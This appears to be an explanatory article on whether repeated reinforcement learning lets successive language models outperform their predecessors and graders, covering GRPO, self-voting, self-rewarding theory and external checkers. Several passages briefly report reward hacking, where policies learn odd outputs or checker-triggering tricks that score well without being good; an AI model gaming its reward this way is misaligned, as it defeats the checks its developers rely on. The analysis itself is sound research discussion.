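# Repeated reinforcement learning on language models: do successive generations outperform the models that trained them?

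## How the training loops work and what it means to outperform

In pretraining, a developer feeds a large language model an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal weights so that it gives more probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next. The resulting pretrained model can continue any text, including text that opens with a question. If it is given the same maths problem a hundred times, it will write a hundred somewhat different answers, some of which may be right, because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, uses this variation. The model writes several answers, something grades them, and an algorithm makes the answers with good grades more probable.

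A developer can then do the same with the improved model, and again with the one after that. Another AI model, the model's own votes, or a program that checks answers can supply the grades instead of people, so the loop can run with little human labour. A model might therefore keep improving well past the level of whatever trained it. Testing this means checking whether each pass through the loop produces a better model than the last, and whether the model can become better at the task than the source of its grades. The answer also depends on what "better" means, since a model can beat its predecessor on one reasonable measure and do worse on another.

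### One pass through the loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each round, or generation, the policy writes answers, a grader gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and an update to the policy produces its successor. The policy before the update is the predecessor.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a convenient algorithm for seeing the steps. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in DeepSeek's experiments, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then measures every answer against its own group:

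advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct answers somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network.

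If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, their grades all equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. The same holds if all 16 are right. With right-or-wrong grades, the loop therefore learns only from questions that the current policy answers correctly sometimes but not always.

GRPO limits each update in two ways. Changing a token's probability stops improving the objective once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range. GRPO also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. Drift is measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the same text and grows as those probabilities diverge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual form as reward minus β times the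 drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO adds the same penalty directly to the loss that the update minimises.

The penalty exists because graders are imperfect. A policy that moves far enough from its starting point can produce odd text that scores well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. The penalty can also keep training stable when the grader is sound. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the error rate of GRPO without the penalty rose as training continued on tasks that gave a reward only at the end.

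### How one round feeds the next

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keeps the reference model fixed for a whole run, so the penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* updates the reference model at the start of each round by replacing it with a copy of the current policy. It then trains the policy for a number of steps and retrains the grader on the policy's new answers mixed with 10% of older data, because a grader trained on an earlier policy's answers may score a later policy's answers inaccurately. DeepSeek ran two such rounds, and most of the gain came in the first.

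*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger run. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was weighted a fortieth as heavily as in *DeepSeekMath*. Single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 26 rounds if each reference model counts as a round, or more than ten thousand if each update does. Rounds have no standard size, so three rounds in one experiment can involve far less training than a single round in another.

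DeepSeek tested whether it matters that the training answers come from the latest policy, using a small model of 1.3 billion parameters. One version trained on correct answers from the initial model, the other on correct answers from the policy as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh answers later did clearly better. So letting the successor write its own training material can help, at least where a reliable grader filters it.

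### Where the reward comes from

An AI judge is the most flexible grader. A language model picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer, and the policy learns from those verdicts. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. DeepSeek used a similar method to make R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, more helpful. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 of the pairs with clear verdicts. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer use led to reward hacking.

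A model can be trained on its own majority vote, without a second model or an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards each attempt that matches it.

An external checker grades a model's output without using a language model. It may compare a final answer with a known solution, run a program against tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. DeepSeek used the first two kinds for mathematics and code, and rejected learned reward models for those tasks because it expected the model to exploit them during large-scale training. A checker can still be incomplete, since a faulty program may pass every test it is given.

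In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the graders from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, code execution, learned judges, and the model's own confidence and self-agreement. They observe that researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement with more reliable graders. The literature is very young, and the papers differ in much besides the grader, so this pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as a result.

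### AlphaGo Zero

Much of the optimism about such loops goes back to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program began with random play and no human games to learn from. After three days of playing itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), concluded that systems of this type can perform "much better than those that rely on human expertise".

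The program has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows moves that look promising or that the search has rarely tried, reaches a new position, and uses the network's estimate for that position to update the ratings of the moves that led there. Moves that continue to look good get the most visits, and the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network so that its own probabilities match those of the search and its estimate matches the actual winner. The next search uses this better network, so it is stronger too. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme, usually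 called expert iteration, in which a planner improves on an apprentice's decisions, the apprentice copies the planner, and the cycle repeats.

This worked because every generation of the network trained on play far stronger than its own. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

The rules of Go determined exactly which position followed each move, so the search explored real continuations, and they scored every finished game without error. Playing against itself also gave the program an opponent of its own strength at all times, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as a natural curriculum from easy to hard. DeepMind built a comparison between generations into the loop. A new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could generate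 training games. The published loop in *DeepSeekMath* has no such test, so the new policy replaces the old one whether or not it is better.

A language model with an external checker has the scoring half of this arrangement, because a proof checker evaluates a finished proof roughly as the rules determine the result of a finished game. It lacks the search half, a dependable way to turn its own first attempt into a much better one. DeepSeek tried to build such a search for R1 and gave up. Text has vastly more possible continuations than chess, limiting the branching left the search stuck in local optima, and a network that could judge half-finished reasoning proved very hard to train. Search with a ready-made value model did help at answer time, but *DeepSeek-R1* calls repeated improvement through self-search "a significant challenge". DeepSeek added that its failure did not show the approach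 to be hopeless, and *DeepSearch* (2025) later put a tree search inside the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported the best mathematics scores for that size. That result does not establish whether the gain would compound over generations, as it did in Go.

A language model graded by an AI judge or a vote also lacks dependable scoring. *SPADE* (2026) lists further obstacles to moving self-play out of games, including sparse rewards and an environment made of open-ended language. Molfetta and colleagues respond by keeping the search in board games, where it works, and turning the records of a game-playing expert into lessons for a language model. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. They use an outside expert because, they argue, training material that a learner helps to produce stays tied to the learner's own errors.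 The gain came from a stronger teacher in another domain, so it doesn't show whether a language model can surpass itself by training on its own output.

### Three comparisons

For most language models, the closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's search is writing many answers and choosing among them, so "the successor outperforms the predecessor" can mean quite different things.

Most papers compare models by pass@1, their accuracy when given one attempt at each problem. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. This gain is useful because a user normally wants one answer, but the successor may not have learned any new solutions. It may just produce on the first attempt what the predecessor produced on one attempt in four.

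A more demanding test compares the successor's single answers with the predecessor's best results from many samples. Two common scores for many samples are maj@N and pass@k. Maj@N is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among N samples, and choosing that answer doesn't require knowing the correct one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best attempt, so a model can achieve that score in practice only where a checker is available.

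Their method of estimating pass@k has become standard. For each problem, draw n samples with n at least as large as k, count the number c that are correct, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample draws that contain no correct answer. With 50 correct answers among 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.948. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, gives 0.944, which is also the figure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints, rounded, for this case. The error is small here because n is large. With 10 samples of which one is correct, the shortcut puts pass@10 at 0.65 although one of the ten attempts did succeed.

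The choice of measure can change which model appears better. OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample (pass@1) and 70.2% with a hundred (pass@100). Its successor Codex-S, which had further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% with one sample. Codex-S therefore beat Codex when each had one sample, but that score was far below what Codex could reach with a hundred samples and tests to check them. The extra training was supervised, but the arithmetic is the same for reinforcement learning. The sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, also matters. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a low temperature for pass@1 and a high one for pass@100, so a comparison at a single temperature can understate what one of the models can do.

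For R1 on AIME 2024, the three scores are closer together: 79.8% for a single answer, 86.7% for a vote and 90.0% for pass@64. The competition has thirty problems, so the last two scores differ by one problem. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised maj@K but left pass@K unchanged. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental abilities. Researchers have since disputed how far this finding generalises.

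When a question has two possible answers, majority voting helps if the model is usually right and hurts if it is usually wrong. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a vote of three is right when two or three of the samples are, which happens 0.432 + 0.216 = 64.8% of the time. A vote of five is right 68.3% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 35.2% with a vote of three and 31.7% with a vote of five. On a test split evenly between these two kinds of question, a vote of five scores 50%, the same as a single answer, but makes the model more consistent on both halves. Voting works better on real mathematics problems because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer only has to be the most common.

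If a successor learned to match its predecessor's majority vote of five on the question the predecessor gets right 60% of the time, a single answer from the successor would be right 68.3% of the time. That would beat the predecessor's single answers but only equal its vote. This is sharpening, in which training moves probability onto answers the model already favoured. Theorists have proved results about when it works and where it ends.

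The remaining comparison is between the policy and its grader at the task itself. This comparison does not apply when the grader is a program that runs tests, because the program cannot write code. When the grader is a vote, its ability is the predecessor's maj@N, and when a model judges its own answers, the grader's ability is the predecessor's accuracy as a solver. With a separate AI judge, the comparison becomes a distinct question, because a model may recognise a good answer that it could not have written. The amount by which a model is better at judging answers than producing them is the generation-verification gap, and this gap might allow a policy to outperform its judge.

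To tell whether a model outperforms its grader, we need to check which grader supplied the reward for each skill. DeepSeek-V3 supplied the preferences behind R1's helpfulness reward, but the reward for mathematics and code came from rules and compilers. R1's large lead over V3 in competition mathematics and programming is therefore not evidence that a model surpassed its grader.

### Reading a series of gains

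Suppose a loop adds 8 points to a benchmark score in its first round, 4 in its second and 2 in its third. Each generation has outperformed the last, but if each gain continues to be half the one before, the total gain will approach 16 points and never exceed it. The first three rounds already account for 14 of those points. In general, when each gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, the limit is the first gain divided by one minus that fraction. The limit depends heavily on the fraction. If the second gain had been 5 points instead of 4, and the gains had kept shrinking at that rate, the limit would be about 21 points.

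Three rounds are also too few to show that a limit exists. If each round's gain is 8 points divided by the round number (8, 4, 2.7, 2), the total can keep growing until it reaches the top of the scale. If the gain halves each round (8, 4, 2, 1), the total never exceeds 16 points. After three rounds the two totals differ by only 0.7 points, less than the 3.3 points that a single problem is worth on a thirty-problem test like AIME.

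Scores across a series can also level off because the models already solve every problem on the test. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the five versions that DeepSeek built on the way to R1 scored 98.1%, 99.5% and then 100% three times. On the hard problems, the same five versions rose from 17.1% to 34.4%, and the last version still improved on the one before it.

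## Theory of loops in which the model grades itself

A model that learns only from its own votes or scores gets no outside information about the right answers. Under some assumptions, researchers can therefore work out where repeated training should end up. Most of the results start from a formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift from the reference model.

### The update rule

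Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to question x, and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. Training with a drift penalty tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy itself writes. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))], where r is the reward. The product π_ref × exp(r/β) doesn't generally add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, π*, and the objective becomes

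β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no influence on Z. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions match, so the best possible policy is π* itself:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Each response's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. Two responses with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities, and a response with zero probability stays at zero however good it is.

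He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply this formula to majority voting. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the unsupervised kind does without an answer key.) The reward is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. If the majority answer has probability p, one full update gives

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

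The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) with each full update. Suppose β = 1, which makes the factor about 2.72, and the leading answer starts at 40%, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the current policy becomes the new reference model after each round, three full updates raise the odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, which are probabilities of 64%, 83% and 93%. The rise is faster with a smaller β. At β = 0.1, a single full update would take the leading answer from 40% to above 99.9%.

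The calculation is the same whether or not the leading answer is right. If it is wrong, and the right answer starts in second place with a probability of 30%, the same three updates cut that probability to 18%, then 8%, then 3%. The chance that ten attempts include at least one right answer falls from 97% before the first update to 30% after the third.

### Where repeated majority voting ends

He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for this kind of training. It has two assumptions:

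- Stable majority: the majority answer to a question is the same in every round as it was at the start.
- Effective learning: every update raises the probability of that answer.

By the theorem, the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 100% at a geometric rate of e^(−1/β). With β = 1, the gap to 100% shrinks to roughly 37% of its previous size each round. Responses that end in any other answer disappear, but those that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the final model can still reach that answer through several lines of reasoning.

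The effective-learning assumption seems too weak to guarantee that rate by itself. A probability that rose from 40% to 45%, then 47.5%, then 48.75% would satisfy it at every step and never pass 50%. The geometric rate applies to full updates, but real training usually takes one gradient step per vote, which is only part of a full update. Reaching 100% therefore also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly.

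If the theorem does apply, the final model answers each question with the answer that the initial model's majority vote would have given. Its single-answer accuracy therefore ends at the initial model's maj@N, and voting among the final model's answers does not raise it further because they all agree.

He and colleagues extend the analysis to methods that reward the model's own confidence, for example by rewarding low entropy (little spread in its predictions). They conclude that these methods also sharpen the initial distribution, although their end points differ in detail.

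### When the majority changes

A vote among a few samples can pick an answer other than the model's most likely one. Suppose the two most likely answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, and the second wins a vote of eight samples. One full update with β = 1 raises the second answer to 59% and cuts the first to 25%, so the next vote will probably pick the second again. On close questions, the answer the loop settles on can therefore depend on chance in an early vote. The stable-majority assumption is safe only with many samples or a clear leader.

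The more important problem is that a language model uses the same weights for every question rather than storing a separate distribution for each, so an update that rewards one answer to one question also changes the answers to others. He et al. trained a small model on six mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong answers, and the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The model's initial majority answer to a question therefore doesn't strictly limit what it can learn. Training on other questions could make the right answer the new majority, and further rounds would then reinforce it.

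The same effect can also lower accuracy. In He and colleagues' long runs on large sets of questions, accuracy eventually fell, which would not happen if every question settled on its initial majority answer. The theorem describes how self-voting affects a single question in isolation, so it does not determine whether the side effects on other questions will help or hurt. I know of no general argument that they should help.

 

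### The generation-verification gap

A vote is a crude grader, since it can never prefer a minority answer. A model that reads its own answers and judges them might do better, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the generation-verification gap an exact definition. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that grades them,

gap(f, g) = accuracy of f's answers after reweighting by g's grades − accuracy of f's answers

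The reweighting can use the exp(reward/β) factor above or discard answers with low grades. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain from its own judgement. The gain from one round of training is at least the gap minus what the update loses in copying the reweighted answers.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and as a judge it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 60% of all its answers, and 67% of those are right. The gap is the difference between this 67% and the original 50%, or 17 points. If the model accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. With majority voting, the accepted answers are those that match the most common answer, so the gap is the accuracy of the majority answer (maj@N) minus the average accuracy of a single answer (pass@1). This gap is zero once all the answers agree.

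Gains after the first round depend on whether the judge can catch the errors that remain. If it caught them at the same rate each round, accuracy in this example would rise from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. If it accepted the same wrong answers every time, accuracy would stay at 67% after the first round, because that round would have removed every error the judge could catch.

Song and colleagues' results were closer to the pessimistic case. They trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models did not take noticeably longer. When the 7-billion-parameter model graded answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap nearly vanished after one round. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, perhaps because the models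 rejected rare correct answers. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the number of rounds may be different for current models.

Accuracy can also rise by more than the gap when a model learns the required answer format. Song and colleagues found that this explained the excess in the first round for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. With only a benchmark score, the extra gain would have looked like better reasoning.

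The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, it stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for recognising it. The model also has to be able to do the checking itself, so only the largest models gained much on small sudoku puzzles, even though a finished grid is easy to check in principle. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller versions had gaps near zero.

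Song and colleagues also paired different writers and judges. The gap grew with the capability of the judge and shrank with the capability of the writer, whose errors became harder to detect. As a policy trained against a fixed AI judge improves, it should therefore gain less and less from the judge's feedback.

### What sharpening can extract

One general reason to doubt that a model can teach itself anything is the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, which implies that processing a model's outputs cannot create information that the model didn't contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this limit in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* but argue that self-training can still help, because a model may contain good answers that are hard to extract.

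The theory's main example uses the probability of a whole response as the reward. A model can calculate this for any response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard. Suppose a model starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it chooses evenly between two endings, and after "B" it chooses one ending 90% of the time. Picking the most likely token at each step produces a response that starts with "A" and has a probability of 30%, but the most probable response starts with "B" and has a probability of 36%.

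Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on nearly all questions, it puts nearly all its probability on the initial model's most probable response. If the reward is the logarithm of a response's initial probability, the update rule raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities before rescaling, so responses at 50%, 30% and 20% move to about 66%, 24% and 11%. The order of the responses cannot change, so the initial model's most probable response stays the most probable.

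This end point can differ from the majority answer. Suppose one response has a probability of 10% and gives the answer 7, while ten differently worded responses have 6% each and give the answer 8. The majority answer is then 8, even though the most probable response gives 7. Huang and colleagues treat voting as another form of self-reward, and in their tests of choosing among samples, voting generally helped more than response probability did.

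There is also a proven lower limit on the number of samples needed. For algorithms that learn only by sampling responses from the initial model and reading off their probabilities, this number grows in the worst case with the average of 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the best-rated response. If p is one in a thousand, the model has to write about a thousand responses to expect to see that response once. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this limit for some mathematically simple classes of model, but its target is still the response that the initial model rated highest.

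Sharpening helps only if the responses a model rates highly tend to be right. In Huang and colleagues' tests, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and one round of training raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on MATH by 19% relative to its usual token-by-token answers. But choosing the most probable of many samples sometimes made results worse. One cause was a weak initial model. Another was that short responses tend to be more probable, so the selection favoured answers that skipped useful reasoning. For most questions, at least one of 50 samples was correct, so a better grader could have found more correct answers than either self-reward did.

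### Does self-rewarding escape its starting point?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a result that seems to conflict with these ceilings. They study a loop that rewards each response with the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it, and conclude that dependence on the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

The theorem bounds the share of questions on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

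1 / (γ δ √n) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of training examples per round and T is the number of rounds. The initial model affects the result through κ₀, the average over questions of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives its top response. A model that gives its top response a probability of 1% on every question has κ₀ = 100. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, which is the result Fu and colleagues emphasise.

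But they bound the model's uncertainty, and a model can be certain and wrong. A final model that gave the same wrong answer to a question every time would count as a complete success on that question. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

With exact updates, the loop also keeps the initial model's top response. For example, if three responses start at 40%, 35% and 25%, and each round squares and rescales the probabilities, they reach 73%, 25% and 2% after three rounds. The effect of the initial model's low confidence fades, but its preferences still determine where the loop ends, which is consistent with the ceiling. Training on a limited sample could change the top response by chance, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the new one to be better.

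The assumptions weaken even the result about confidence. One is that the class of models under training contains the ideal updated policy. Another is that the log-probabilities of the top response and the runner-up differ by at least γ on every question in every round. The most problematic is that c, the lowest probability the model assigns to its top response on any question in any round, is not tiny. This rules out much of the uncertainty that the theorem is supposed to overcome.

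Because c also covers the initial model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The term that decays is therefore never larger than the 1/√c term that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. c is also likely to be tiny for long responses. If the model gives each token on its top path a probability of 90%, a 100-token response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a 500-token response about 1 in 10²³. The bound is then useful only if the number of training examples is extremely large.

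### Self-play against a fixed set of answers

Self-play can change a model's preferred answer if it brings in outside data. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts with questions and human answers. In each round, the previous model answers the questions, and training teaches the new model to favour the human answers over its predecessor's. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

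For the usual form of the method, an ideal update gives

new probability ∝ old probability × (human probability / old probability)^(1/λ)

where λ controls the size of the step. This is the update rule from the start of the section, with λ in place of β and log(human probability / old probability) as the reward. The reward is positive for answers that people give more often than the model does, and negative for answers that the model overuses. When the two distributions match, every reward is zero and the model stops changing. Chen and colleagues prove that the human distribution is a fixed point and that, with a suitable λ, no other distribution is, provided the model is able to represent the human distribution at all.

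Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people give one of them 80% of the time while the model gives it 20% of the time. At λ = 2, successive rounds raise the model's rate to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77%. Each generation is closer to the data than the last, but the gains shrink as the rate approaches its limit of 80%. The model's most likely answer also changes, which exact self-voting could not achieve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target limits performance. In their own experiments, the target answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so in practice the model was learning to imitate another AI.

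A model that imitates people perfectly could still become more accurate than a typical person by training on the majority vote among its own answers. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time, the model's single answers are also right 60% of the time, but the majority vote will be right more often. The extra accuracy would come from combining many people's answers, and it would also have a limit.

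*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a method with a longer history in robotics. In this method, one player looks for a scoring rule that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to match the expert's. In SPIN, the language model plays both parts. The paper shows that this amounts to reducing a statistical distance between the model and the source of the data, and that the type of distance depends on the training loss.

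The game also provably approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds, so halving the bound on the remaining gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof applies to an average of the models from all the rounds, whereas developers normally use the last one. It also requires a linear loss and a limit on the size of the rewards, which SPIN does not enforce. The result therefore supports the general idea that training converges, but it does not guarantee that each SPIN model will be better than the one before.

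Li and colleagues extend the analysis to several methods that use a preference judge instead of a fixed set of answers, and conclude that existing self-play algorithms cannot produce unlimited gains by iteration alone. Training with a judge, though, targets the behaviour the judge prefers. A judge that reliably recognises good proofs could train a policy to write proofs that the judge could not write itself, while one that prefers confident mistakes would train the policy to make them.

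## Theory of loops with an external checker

A loop with an external checker avoids the ceilings on self-grading because the checker can reward a right answer to which the model assigns a low probability. A majority vote can never reward an answer that the model gives less often than another, and a model that judges its own work tends to miss its own mistakes. Even with a checker, the model learns nothing until it finds an answer that passes, and it also learns from any wrong answer that the checker accepts.

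### The no-new-information objection

The data-processing inequality is the usual basis for the objection that a model cannot learn from its own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, write this out for a training loop. Let X be the target ability, P_t the model in round t, and Q_t the data it generates. Q_t depends only on P_t and random sampling, and the next model depends only on P_t and Q_t. The inequality then gives

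I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No training algorithm can get around this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model generates data or learns from it.

The proof assumes that the loop receives no signal about X except through the model. Wang and colleagues point out that external data or ground-truth verification breaks this assumption. With a checker, the next model also depends on the checker's verdicts, which depend on whether the answers are right. A single verdict may add very little information. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, each verdict carries 0.14 bits on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. But a loop can collect millions of verdicts. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026),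 a paper sceptical of self-improvement, also accepts that independent verification can supply new input.

Proof checkers are a harder case because a language model may already know the fixed rules of logic they apply, and those rules determine which proofs are valid. In classical information theory, anything that follows with certainty from what a learner already has contains no new information, so the checker's verdicts would seem to add nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) argues that the classical theory assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. An unlimited learner could have worked out perfect play from those rules, but a real one has to play the games to find out what works. The paper defines epiplexity as a measure of the structure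 that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and argues that computation can create more of this structure. The measure does not show whether the structure will help with a particular task.

The same reply applies to the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, which needs no checker. So the inequality alone isn't enough to tell loops that work from loops that don't. The practical advantage of a checker is that the model's mistakes don't carry over into the checker's grades.

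### Learning from rare successes

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer in the rest. A majority vote would reward the wrong answer and make the right one rarer. A checker rewards only the right answer, which the model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding at least once in 100 attempts. Training on that success raises the solve rate for the next round. With the checker's reward and β = 1, the update rule for self-grading loops raises the solve rate from 2% to 5.3%, 13.1%, 29% and 53% over four full updates.

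As the solve rate rises from a low level, GRPO also has more chances to learn, because a group of answers that are all wrong provides no training signal. With 16 attempts per group, the chance of at least one success is 28% when the solve rate is 2%, 58% when it is 5.3%, and 89% when it is 13.1%.

The checker can reward only what the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success.

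For a single question in isolation, a perfect checker raises the performance ceiling from the initial model's maj@N to roughly its pass@k, where k is the number of attempts that training allows. To exceed that ceiling, the model must apply what it learns from solved problems to unsolved ones.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model outperforming the one that generated its training data. Feng and colleagues trained a small network on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). Its first choice was within 1% of the correct answer for 20% of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that accurate for 60% of matrices, but using the network's own probabilities to choose among the 50 gave an accurate answer for only 19%. They then ran the network on new matrices,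 kept the first choices that a perfect checker accepted, and trained a fresh network on up to 10 million of them. The fresh network was nearly twice as accurate as the first. Its training set contained only matrices that the first network had solved with its first choice, so the extra successes came from generalising to other matrices.

### When the checker makes mistakes

If a checker accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

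share of accepted answers that are right = s / (s + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the solve rate. At a solve rate of 2%, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers produces a training set that is 67% right. If it accepts 10% of them, only 17% of the training set is right. Wrong answers are so common at this stage that even a small fraction of them can outnumber the right ones. Once the solve rate reaches 20%, the 1% error leaves 96% of accepted answers right.

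As with a model that judges its own answers, later rounds help only if the checker can catch the errors that remain. If the checker accepts a random 10% of wrong answers, and each new model reproduces the mix of answers accepted from its predecessor, the solve rate rises from 2% to 17%, 67% and then 95% over three rounds. If it always accepts the same 10%, such as programs that use a particular trick to pass the tests, the solve rate rises to 17% in the first round and stays there.

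*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random checker errors in a simplified model of GRPO. The direction of learning depends on J, the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy rises if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. As long as J is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not its end point. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted grades, learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted.

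Systematic errors have less predictable effects than random ones. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that they can delay learning, make it plateau, or make it collapse, and neither J nor the overall error rate reliably indicated which would occur. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they sometimes also lower final accuracy, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop or reverse progress even if they are rare at first. Errors can also occur with formal proofs, because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

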